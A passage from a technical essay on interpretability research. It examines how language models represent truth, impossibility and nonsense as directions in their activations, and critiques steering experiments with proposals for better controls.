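| True | 2 | 0 |
| Contingently false | −2 | 0 |
| Necessarily false | −1 | 6 |

The truth direction separates the true statement from the other two, but it wrongly places the necessary falsehood slightly closer to the true statement than the contingent falsehood is. The step from the contingent to the necessary falsehood is $(1, 6)$, at about 81° to the truth direction. Lee likewise found that the truth and impossibility directions were nearly perpendicular.

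A truth direction is fitted to true and contingently false statements, so these naturally end up at its two extremes. Other kinds of statement will tend to fall between them, even if the direction has nothing to do with those kinds. The middle position of impossible statements therefore doesn't show that the model treats them as truer than false ones. It would be useful to check where semantic anomalies fall on the truth direction. If they fell in the same region as necessary falsehoods, the middle would just be where statements fall by default when their kind wasn't used to fit the direction. Either way, the middle position of impossible statements counts against the idea that impossibility is an extreme form of falsehood.

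### What the model answered

Lee also had the model classify the statements in words. It called 12 of the 15 contingent falsehoods, such as "Napoleon visited Australia", a "contradiction". Its activations still separated false statements from impossible ones almost perfectly, so its answers alone could have hidden the distinction. If the model also called most of the necessary falsehoods contradictions, the impossibility direction probably does not merely reflect the answer it was about to give.

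Other models also overreport inconsistency. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) tests four models on sets of statements that refer to one another's truth in a circle but still have exactly one consistent solution. The models called these sets inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than matched sets without the circle. The difference was in the same direction in all four models and was largest in Gemma. The models made this mistake less often on logically equivalent conditions that did not mention truth, so the underlying logic doesn't fully explain it. A model's use of words like "contradiction" is therefore weak evidence of what its activations distinguish.

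### How much 15 topics can show

The ranking may not be perfect despite the AUC of 1.00, because one wrong comparison out of 225 would still round to 1.00. The direction's best balanced accuracy was 0.97, at layer 15, which matches one mistake among 30 statements. A perfect ranking could still produce that mistake if the threshold was slightly misplaced. After correcting for the search across layers, the p-value was 0.018, so the separation is unlikely to be due to chance.

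A bigger concern is that the two kinds of falsehood may also differ in wording. Contradictions often have a recognisable construction, such as doing something "without" doing it, and testing on held-out topics does not remove that cue. A classifier that used only the wording would show how much of the separation wording could explain.

The angles need more caution than the rankings. Activations in Gemma 3 4B have 2,560 entries, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Errors in estimating a direction therefore push the cosine towards zero. Suppose a researcher estimates the *same* direction $u$ twice, with independent errors three times as long as $u$. The expected cosine between the two estimates is roughly

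$$\frac{\lVert u \rVert^2}{\lVert u \rVert^2 + (3\lVert u \rVert)^2} = \frac{1}{10}.$$

The two estimates look almost perpendicular even though they estimate the same direction. A good control would be to derive the impossibility direction twice, from different halves of the topics, and measure the cosine between the two versions. A near-zero cosine between the impossibility and truth directions would be strong evidence that they differ if the two versions had a cosine of 0.9 with each other, but very weak evidence if they had a cosine of 0.1.

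Lee also found that the impossibility direction partly overlaps the direction for semantic anomalies, though the two remain distinguishable. Here the bias can run the other way. Suppose that a researcher measures both directions from the same comparison class, and that the three class means $n$ (necessary falsehoods), $a$ (anomalies) and $b$ (the comparison class) are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Then

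$$\cos\theta = \frac{(n - b)\cdot(a - b)}{\lVert n - b \rVert\,\lVert a - b \rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5.$$

Necessary falsehoods and anomalies have nothing in common in this example, but the two directions overlap substantially, only because both point away from $b$.

Features from a sparse autoencoder also give some support for a real connection between impossible and anomalous statements. Features selective for impossible statements also responded to anomalous ones, but rarely to contingent falsehoods. This evidence isn't fully independent, since the features come from the same model's activations on the same small set of statements. Lee describes the findings as exploratory and correlational, and stresses that the proximity of impossible and anomalous statements in one model does not make impossible statements meaningless.

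The angle between two directions is also hard to interpret unless the researcher says what was removed from them first. Du and Hu compared their direction for impossible questions with one for refusing harmful requests. The average cosine was 0.240 in the full activation space, but 0.097 after they removed the main variation among answerable questions from both directions. Much of the apparent overlap came from topic, format and sentence structure.

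### Logical and physical impossibility

Lee's necessary falsehoods and the source set's impossible events are impossible for different reasons. Fire might chill a drink under different laws of nature, but no change in those laws would let Napoleon visit Egypt without going there. Lee tests five kinds of statement but has no separate category for events that only physics rules out, and Lepori and colleagues do not test contradictions. So Lee's results don't show that the modal difference vector for impossible events is distinct from a truth direction.

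Du and Hu study a form of impossibility closer to Lee's. Their questions break formal rules, as division by zero does. Some of the programming questions resemble category mistakes, such as asking whether a number starts with a certain character, which only text can do. Du and Hu deliberately keep their questions separate from questions whose answer is missing from the supplied passage and questions that assume something false, which also lack a good answer.

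Du and Hu's controls suggest that the direction does not just measure difficulty. It separated impossible questions from answerable ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.61 for separating hard answerable questions from easy ones. But it did not fully separate impossibility from falsehood. When Du and Hu applied the method to questions with false premises, the AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.90. At the upper end of that range, the direction reflects something that impossible questions and false assumptions share. However, if these scores are also orientation-invariant, they don't show whether false-premise questions fell on the impossible side.

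Could one direction serve for both logical and physical impossibility? In a weak sense it almost certainly could. Suppose physical impossibility moves an activation by $(1, 0)$ and logical impossibility moves it by $(0, 1)$. These are perpendicular and have nothing in common, but the direction $(1, 1)$ detects both:

$$(1, 0)\cdot(1, 1) = 1, \qquad (0, 1)\cdot(1, 1) = 1.$$

A direction derived from a mixture of physical and logical examples would probably be something like $(1, 1)$, and its success would not show that the model groups the two kinds together. A more informative experiment would derive the direction from one kind and test it on the other. In this example, the direction derived from physical examples would score at chance on contradictions.

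The drink sentences would suit such an experiment if we added "Someone chilled a drink without cooling it." This sentence should lie near the one about fire if the model has a general representation of what can't happen, but nearer the one about yesterday if contradictions belong with nonsense. Lee's partial overlap between necessary falsehood and anomaly favours the second prediction. So does Hume's test of imagination, by which a mountain without a valley is impossible in a way that a golden mountain isn't. The new ending is longer than the others and contains a negative word, so the experiment would also need possible sentences of the same form, such as "Someone chilled a drink without spilling it."

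### Statements that are neither true nor false

A truth direction runs from false to true, but some statements belong at neither end. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, on true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Neither place exists, even in fiction, so a model is unlikely to have learned anything for or against the statement.

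When given statements that were neither true nor false, probes fitted only to true and false statements often confidently classified them as one or the other, even though the probes could abstain. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore trained three probes, each of which picks out one class from the other two, and combined their outputs. The combined probe distinguished all three classes much better and generalised best to new subjects. The researchers conclude that the models encode a third signal, distinct from those for true and false.

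They also report that the directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. That finding partly follows from the third class. Suppose the average true statement is at $(1, 0)$, the average false one at $(-1, 0)$ and the average statement about invented things at $(0, h)$. With difference of means, the direction from the other two classes to "true" is $(1.5, -h/2)$, and the corresponding direction to "false" is $(-1.5, -h/2)$. The cosine between them is

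$$\cos\theta = \frac{h^2 - 9}{h^2 + 9}.$$

This cosine is −1 if $h = 0$, when the third class lies halfway between true and false. It rises to −0.5 if the three classes are equally far apart ($h \approx 1.73$), and to 0 if $h = 3$. A cosine above −1 is therefore good evidence that the third class is off the line between true and false. It is weaker evidence that truth and falsehood are encoded asymmetrically, because the cosine can exceed −1 even when they are symmetrical, as in this example.

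The third signal differs from impossibility and nonsense. A city called Staakess could easily exist in a country called Marbate, but the statement lacks a truth value for the model because the names are unfamiliar. A probe might partly detect the strange names themselves. By contrast, "Someone chilled a drink using yesterday" combines familiar words that do not fit together. Testing both kinds of sentence in one experiment would show whether "unknown" and "inconceivable" have separate directions.

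### Familiar fiction and unfamiliar names

Unfamiliarity and fiction have very different effects. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added statements from well-known fiction to the same collection, such as one placing Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, in the Pacific Ocean. They first measured how far each kind of statement was from true ones using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into another.

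They then trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, relabelled either the unfamiliar statements or the fictional ones as "true", and trained it again. The activations stayed the same, so any change in the boundary came from the labels. The last two columns give the share of test statements whose predicted label changed after relabelling, calculated from the counts in the paper.

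| Subject | Distance from true: false | Distance from true: unfamiliar | Distance from true: fictional | Changed labels: unfamiliar | Changed labels: fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.40 | 0.58 | 2.28 | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| Medicines | 0.29 | 0.44 | 1.30 | 12.2% | 1.2% |
| Word meanings | 0.14 | 0.33 | 1.41 | 40.6% | 9.0% |

In all three subjects, unfamiliar statements were close to the true and false ones, and relabelling them changed the boundary most. Fictional statements formed a separate group much further away. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, since Bikini Bottom appears many times in the stories models are trained on and Staakess is absent from their training data.

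Two other differences could contribute. Unlike the fictional names, the unfamiliar names have almost the same letter patterns as the real ones, so some of the distance may come from style. The collection also has fewer fictional statements than unfamiliar ones (700 against 1,752 for cities), so relabelling the fictional statements changes fewer training labels.

The separate group for fiction suggests that a modal direction might also track whether a sentence is fictional. Impossible events are common in fantasy, so a direction derived from the drink sentences might partly reflect whether a sentence belongs in a story. Statements about Sherlock Holmes can test this, because he is fictional but nearly everything he does is possible. On a modal direction, "Holmes took a train to Devon" should be at the possible end and "Holmes took a train to the Sun" at the impossible end. If both were at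 the impossible end, the direction would be tracking fiction.

### The real world or the world of the text

Fiction raises a further problem because a story can change what is possible within it. In a story where flames are cold, chilling a drink with fire is possible. A direction might reflect what is possible in reality, what is possible in the story, or a mixture of the two.

How a model represents truth depends heavily on the preceding text. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) derived a direction for factual answers from yes-or-no questions asked with no earlier conversation. Their main model was the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. When they then told the model that it was "opposite day", gave it two examples of reversed answers and tested new questions, the factual and non-factual answers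 swapped sides along the direction.

This could simply have meant that the direction tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore derived a new direction from questions with and without the opposite-day instructions, so that it had to identify factual answers in both settings. They tested it on longer conversations that they had written or collected in advance. In one, the model appeared to make increasingly wild claims about chakras, which are centres of spiritual energy in some Indian traditions, and finally described itself as a god. The projections for general science questions mostly stayed the same, but those for questions about the subject of the conversation reversed, so that false answers projected more strongly towards "factual" than true ones did.

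Explicit stories shifted the projections much less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation living inside the Sun barely moved them, and a story about a language model that becomes conscious moved them somewhat more. In another test, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the projections swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the representations follow the role the model is playing. If so, a conversation in which the model plays a wizard might shift projections onto a modal direction even if a fairy tale does not.

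The effect was somewhat weaker in the smaller, 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, the model Lee used. So even if Lee's directions proved stable in conversation, that would be little evidence that such directions are stable in larger models.

Adarsh and colleagues studied shorter contexts. They measured the difference between "true" and "false" activations with and without a supporting passage. The two differences were nearly perpendicular in early layers and became more alike in the middle ones, but never coincided. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training changed the direction of the difference more than passages that agreed with it. A story with cold flames also contradicts what a model has learned, so it might have a similarly large effect.

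Some of the change in a probe's output has nothing to do with meaning, however. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured how a premise changed the probability that a probe gave to a conclusion. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" should make "The children are wet" more probable. Relevant premises generally had the right effect. But in Llama 2 7B, with a difference-of-means probe and school science questions, an unrelated premise moved the probability by about 0.79 times as much as a relevant one, and a premise made of random characters moved it by about 0.68 times as much. These ratios fell to 0.61 and 0.51 when the researchers trained the probe on examples that included premises.

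Schouten and colleagues also asked whether a model treats a premise as the text presents it or relies on its own assessment, for example when an earlier sentence calls a true statement incorrect. In the later layers of OLMo 7B, the instruction-tuned version followed the text's assertions more than the base version did. Instruction tuning might therefore make a model's representations depend more on what the text asserts.

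Nobody has yet reported comparable tests of modal difference vectors. In their main experiments, Lepori and colleagues present each sentence on its own, and they do not compare impossible events with possible events that never happened. By the definitions of the categories, a story with its own laws of nature could make an impossible event possible, but not an inconceivable one. A researcher could put the drink sentences after a story in which flames are cold, and look for the following changes:

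| Ending | If the direction tracks the real world | If it tracks the story's world |
|---|---|---|
| ice | no change | no change |
| fire | no change | moves towards "possible" |
| yesterday | no change | no change |

The control would be a story of the same length and style with ordinary flames, because even irrelevant text can shift every projection. If $p$ is the projection, with higher values for possible events, the quantity of interest is

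$$D = \left(p_{\text{fire}}^{\text{cold}} - p_{\text{fire}}^{\text{ordinary}}\right) - \left(p_{\text{ice}}^{\text{cold}} - p_{\text{ice}}^{\text{ordinary}}\right).$$

Subtracting the change for "ice" removes any shift that affects all the sentences equally. A result near zero would mean that the direction tracks what is possible in the real world, and a clearly positive one would mean that it tracks what is possible in the story. The same calculation for "yesterday" should give zero either way. If "yesterday" shifted as much as "fire", the direction would be responding to the presence of a fantasy rather than to what the fantasy makes possible.

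## Changing the activations to see whether the model uses the direction

Measuring activations can't establish that a model uses what they contain. Suppose that activations have two entries and that later layers respond only to the second. If the ice sentence has the activation $(2, 1)$ and the fire sentence has $(-2, 1)$, a researcher can tell them apart perfectly from the first entry, but nothing later in the network can. Steering tests whether the rest of the network responds to a direction. While the model generates text, the researcher adds a multiple of that direction at one layer:

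$$h' = h + \alpha u.$$

Here $u$ points towards the category the researcher wants more of, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the example, adding any multiple of $(1, 0)$ would leave the output unchanged. If adding a direction changes the output, later layers must respond to something in that direction. The researcher compares the steered text with unsteered text, and with text produced by adding random vectors of the same length, because adding a large enough vector in any direction can change what a model writes.

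The thing that later layers respond to need not be the modal category. A modal difference vector is the sum of a modal part $m$ and a part $c$ for whatever else changed in every source pair. If later layers respond to the activation through a weight vector $r$, steering changes their response by

$$\alpha\,r \cdot (m + c) = \alpha\,(r \cdot m + r \cdot c).$$

Even if the model made no use of $m$, so that $r \cdot m = 0$, steering could still work through $c$.

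### Children, gardens and drums

Lepori and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B while the models completed 30 new openings, such as "Someone fed the child with a". At every token, they pushed the activations from probable towards improbable, impossible or inconceivable. For each opening, they took the five most likely next tokens, had the model add four more tokens to each, and cut the result where a full stop would have been most probable. They tried multipliers of 3 and 5 and judged that 5 worked better.

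A multiplier of 5 is large, because it moves an activation by five times the average difference between two categories. The researchers also measured that difference only at the full stop but added it at every position. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that in the original work on this method, strengths of +1 and −1 lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by only a couple of percentage points, but GPT-4 and human readers judged open-ended text to be worse at large strengths. The multipliers aren't strictly comparable, because the vectors and models are different.

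The table gives all five completions for four of the published openings, the first two from Gemma and the others from Llama.

| Opening | No steering | Towards impossible | Towards inconceivable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone fed the child with a | spoon, bottle of milk, knife, syringe, glass of water | new song, baby, song, video game, snake | smile, child, good thing, team, different kind of child |
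| Someone protected the garden with a | fence, net, protective fence, plastic sheet, wire fence | new song, cloud, virus, song, flower | team, smile, family, new one, "team" in HTML tags |
| Someone hit the ball with a | bat, golf club, racquet, racket, stick | stick, real, boat, golf course, bow | hammer, bat, club, baseball, ball |
| Someone beat a drum with a | stick, drumstick, spoon, big stick, hammer | drum, man in a boat, French, cat, real drum | hammer, heart, mind, head, brain |

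Steering clearly changed the completions, and some seem to fit the intended category. Protecting a garden with a virus is impossible in any ordinary sense, and beating a drum with a mind is nonsense if taken literally. But Llama's completions for hitting a ball failed, because hitting it with a hammer is unusual but possible, and hitting it with a bat is ordinary. Steering towards "improbable" often changed little. Gemma's completions for measuring furniture were still a tape measure or a ruler, although its completions for protecting a garden included a giant inflatable.

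Some apparent successes depend on how one reads "with". "Someone fed the child with a smile" is nonsense if the smile is the food or the spoon, but most people would take it to mean that the person was smiling. Another of Gemma's completions, fixing a car "with a team", is normal. Openings that end in "using a" avoid this ambiguity, so Gemma's "measured the furniture using a word" is a more convincing example of nonsense.

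The impossible vector didn't always produce impossible completions either. Feeding a child with a song is closer to the inconceivable source sentences than to the impossible ones, because a song is not a physical thing. Other completions fit no category because they are unfinished. "Someone treated the wound using a French" lacks a noun, and "solution of 0" probably ends in a number cut off at its decimal point.

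When steered towards "inconceivable", Gemma also repeated the word "team" in 8 of 20 completions, at least once for each of the four published openings. A vector that made sentences nonsensical should produce different words for different openings, because what counts as nonsense depends on the verb. This vector may partly promote a fixed set of words. Many of those words, such as "smile" and "word", are abstract, so the completions are also consistent with a direction that represents concreteness.

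Lepori and colleagues describe the steering as imperfect. They publish four of the 30 openings per model as examples, too few to tell how often the steering worked across all of them.

### Why rising surprisal is weak evidence

To quantify the effect of steering, Lepori and colleagues used the unsteered model to calculate the surprisal of the first five generated tokens. In both models, surprisal was generally lowest at baseline and rose through the improbable, impossible and inconceivable conditions. Hu and colleagues found the same order for human-written sentences, and Lepori and colleagues take it as a sign that steering had the desired effect.

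The first step in that order was almost inevitable. The unsteered completions are close to the most probable ones under the model that calculates surprisal, so nearly any change to them raises their surprisal.

The order of the three steered conditions is more informative, but the lengths of the vectors could explain it. With the same multiplier of 5, vectors of length 2, 3 and 4, for example, would move the activations by 10, 15 and 20. If larger changes disrupt the text more, surprisal would rise with vector length even if the vectors had nothing to do with possibility. The inconceivable vector could easily be the longest, since the nouns in its source sentences differ most from the ordinary ones.

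Disruption of this kind is common. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that as steering gets stronger, activations can drift away from naturally occurring ones, and the text becomes less fluent and more repetitive. Perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average surprisal per token, rises sharply. However, surprisal isn't a reliable measure of the damage. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) points out that perplexity can be low for mindless repetition and high for fluent text in a complex style.

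Random vectors would be a useful but insufficient control for the surprisal test. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), steering with a direction for fabrication raised a model's perplexity on Wikipedia text to 13.85, while six random directions at the same setting gave 5.67 to 5.85. A direction derived from real differences between texts can therefore disrupt a model far more than a random one, even on unrelated text. If modal difference vectors affect surprisal more than random vectors do, the reason might only be this general disruption.

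### Blind ratings and better controls

A better measure would be the category of the steered sentences, as judged by people. Raters would see the completed sentences in random order, without knowing which vector produced them, and label each one probable, improbable, impossible, nonsense or unfinished. Except for the last, these are the labels that participants used in Hu and colleagues' experiment. For each category $k$, the effect of steering would be

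$$E_k = P(\text{rated } k \mid \text{steered towards } k) - P(\text{rated } k \mid \text{random direction}).$$

A positive $E_k$ would not be enough if every vector just made sentences odder. The vector for "impossible" should also produce more sentences rated impossible than the vector for "inconceivable" does, and the vector for "inconceivable" should produce more sentences rated nonsensical. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) proposes a similar standard for concepts such as Paris. The Paris direction must raise the probability of words for Paris relative to words for a control such as Tokyo, the Tokyo direction must reverse the effect, and random directions must not produce it.

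One random direction is too few to serve as a control. In a steering experiment on story generation, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that a single random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. The intended direction had much larger effects, but an experimenter expecting a small effect could easily mistake a shift of this size for success.

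Sentence probability needs a separate control. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a vector built to favour correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but it favoured whichever answer the model already gave more probability, even when that answer was wrong. In the modal source set, the more possible ending is usually also more probable, so a push away from "probable" might promote unexpected words of any kind.

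The sentence about a parking ticket could separate the two explanations, because models tend to give "brake" a higher probability than "explorer". Pushing the activations towards "inconceivable" should favour "brake" if the direction represents nonsense and "explorer" if it represents unexpectedness.

Even a well-controlled effect can depend on a single word. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tried to turn wrong answers to factual questions into admissions of ignorance by pushing a model's activations just before it began to answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, a push about 0.9 times as long as the activation made 97% of the answers open with words typical of such admissions, such as "As" in "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% became actual admissions. Forcing the model to begin with such a word, without changing its activations, produced admissions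 about as often.

The completions in the modal experiment are only a few words long, so the vector could produce most of its effect just by making certain nouns more likely. Researchers could test this by checking whether the vector raises the probability of "team" equally after every opening, including those where a team makes sense.

Kazei also shows why it is useful to test random directions at several strengths. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, adding the direction at about a third of the activation's length turned 30% of wrong answers into admissions of ignorance, compared with 3–7% for two random directions. At about 0.9 times the activation's length, the rate rose to 40%, but one random direction reached 20%.

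Poor steering results also need careful interpretation. In Qwen3-1.7B, two directions separated the two kinds of response equally well, but one had only half the other's effect on the output. Lepori and colleagues chose their layers by classification accuracy, so the failure with the ball and the hammer might mean that another layer would have been better for steering.

### Questions with no valid answer

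Du and Hu ran a stronger experiment with their impossible mathematics and programming questions, such as 84 ÷ 0 or a request for the eleventh item of a three-item list. They paired each with an answerable question that uses the same operation. A classifier that used only the number of tokens would do no better than chance at telling the two kinds apart (AUC 0.498).

They detected the impossible questions with a mean AUC of 0.939 across 11 instruction-tuned models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, using activations recorded before the model started its answer. Scores for individual combinations of model and subject ranged from 0.841 to 0.993.

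Du and Hu steered four of these models by adding or subtracting the direction. Adding it to the activations for an answerable question should make the model treat the question as invalid. Subtracting it for an impossible question should make the model answer, so they tested subtraction only on questions that the unsteered model had recognised as invalid. The table gives the percentage of responses that changed as intended, minus the percentage for a random direction, at the best of four steering strengths.

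| Model | Maths, added | Maths, subtracted | Code, added | Code, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

Du and Hu's headline range of 33 to 52 points covers the ten largest of these 16 effects, and the other six are smaller but still positive. All 16 are somewhat inflated because Du and Hu chose the best strength on the same questions. Some samples are also small: the largest effect, 52 points, is a net change in 12 of 23 questions. But the results for Mistral are hard to dismiss, because steering worked in both subjects and both directions. When they added the code direction at increasing strengths, its advantage over the random direction was 2, 2, 13 and 35 points.

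This design handles broken text much better than surprisal can. Du and Hu counted responses that broke down into repetition or gibberish as failures to change the answer, so these responses couldn't inflate the effect. At the highest strength, subtracting the maths direction broke 86% of Mistral's responses, and the random direction broke 96%. At a quarter of that strength, only 4% of the steered responses broke down, and the maths direction had its largest effect, 38 points.

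### Who labelled the answers?

The measured effects depend on labels for whether each response recognised that the question was invalid. A language model helped assign these labels under written rules and helped check selected responses a second time. The first author reviewed uncertain cases but not every response, and the labels for Qwen3 8B had no corrections from this second check.

The scoring rules make a large difference to the measured effects. An earlier version of the analysis searched for keywords and gave headline effects of 42 to 100 points. It counted a response as recognising the problem even if the response gave a normal answer, such as 20, and then added an irrelevant warning about errors. For Mistral's code responses, the second check rejected 10 of 37 apparent successes of this sort, although the 35-point effect at the highest strength stayed the same. The exact effect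 sizes would be more trustworthy if people labelled every response without knowing its condition.

### Recognising a problem and answering anyway

The models often answered impossible questions even though their activations distinguished those questions from answerable ones. In the samples from the four steered models, they gave an ordinary answer to 202 of 386 impossible questions, or 52%. One response gave cot(−540°) as 0, but it is undefined because the cotangent is the cosine divided by the sine, and the sine of −540° is 0.

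Du and Hu conclude that the information is present but doesn't reliably reach whatever produces a suitable response. The direction has little in common with the one for refusing harmful requests. It is closer to the difference between impossible questions that the models flagged and those they answered anyway, with an average cosine of about 0.40 in the six main comparisons. The signal therefore tends to be stronger for questions that the models flag, but its strength doesn't determine whether they flag a question.

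Du and Hu also argue that the steering results rule out the possibility that the direction is epiphenomenal. The results do show that later layers *can* respond to it. Whether they do so in ordinary use is less certain, because even the weakest push was five times the standard deviation of the projections that questions normally have. A complementary test would remove the direction instead of adding to it. If $u$ has length 1, the activation becomes

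$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u.$$

If a model stopped flagging impossible questions after the direction was removed, but still answered the others normally, it must have been relying on the direction. Researchers could do the same with modal difference vectors, for example by removing the probable–impossible direction and checking whether the model still gives "fire" a lower probability than "ice" in later sentences about chilling drinks.

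### From impossible questions to impossible events

Du and Hu's design could also be used to study impossible events, but their results may not apply to them, because a model could encode formal and physical impossibility separately.

Steering was less effective for another kind of unanswerable question, where the answer was missing from a supplied passage. Du and Hu found that adding the direction had an effect of only 4 to 24 points on these questions. They couldn't measure the effect of subtracting it, because each unsteered model had recognised at most four of the questions as unanswerable. However, *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) found that steering along such a direction makes a model decline to answer. That direction was chosen partly for how well it steered the model, which may explain the better result.

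A model that gives a value for cot(−540°), which is undefined, has made a mistake, but a model that completes "Someone chilled a drink using" with "fire" may be writing a fantasy story. An impossible completion therefore shows a gap between recognition and action only if the task calls for realism.

Direct questions would make the comparison fairer. A researcher could ask an instruction-tuned model "Is it possible to chill a drink using ice?" while pushing its activations towards "impossible", and "Is it possible to chill a drink using fire?" while pushing them towards "possible". If the model uses the direction to judge possibility, the first answer should move towards "no" and the second towards "yes". To rule out a vector that merely makes the word "no" more likely, the researcher should also ask "Is it *impossible* to chill a drink using ice?", where pushing towards "impossible" should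 move the answer towards "yes".
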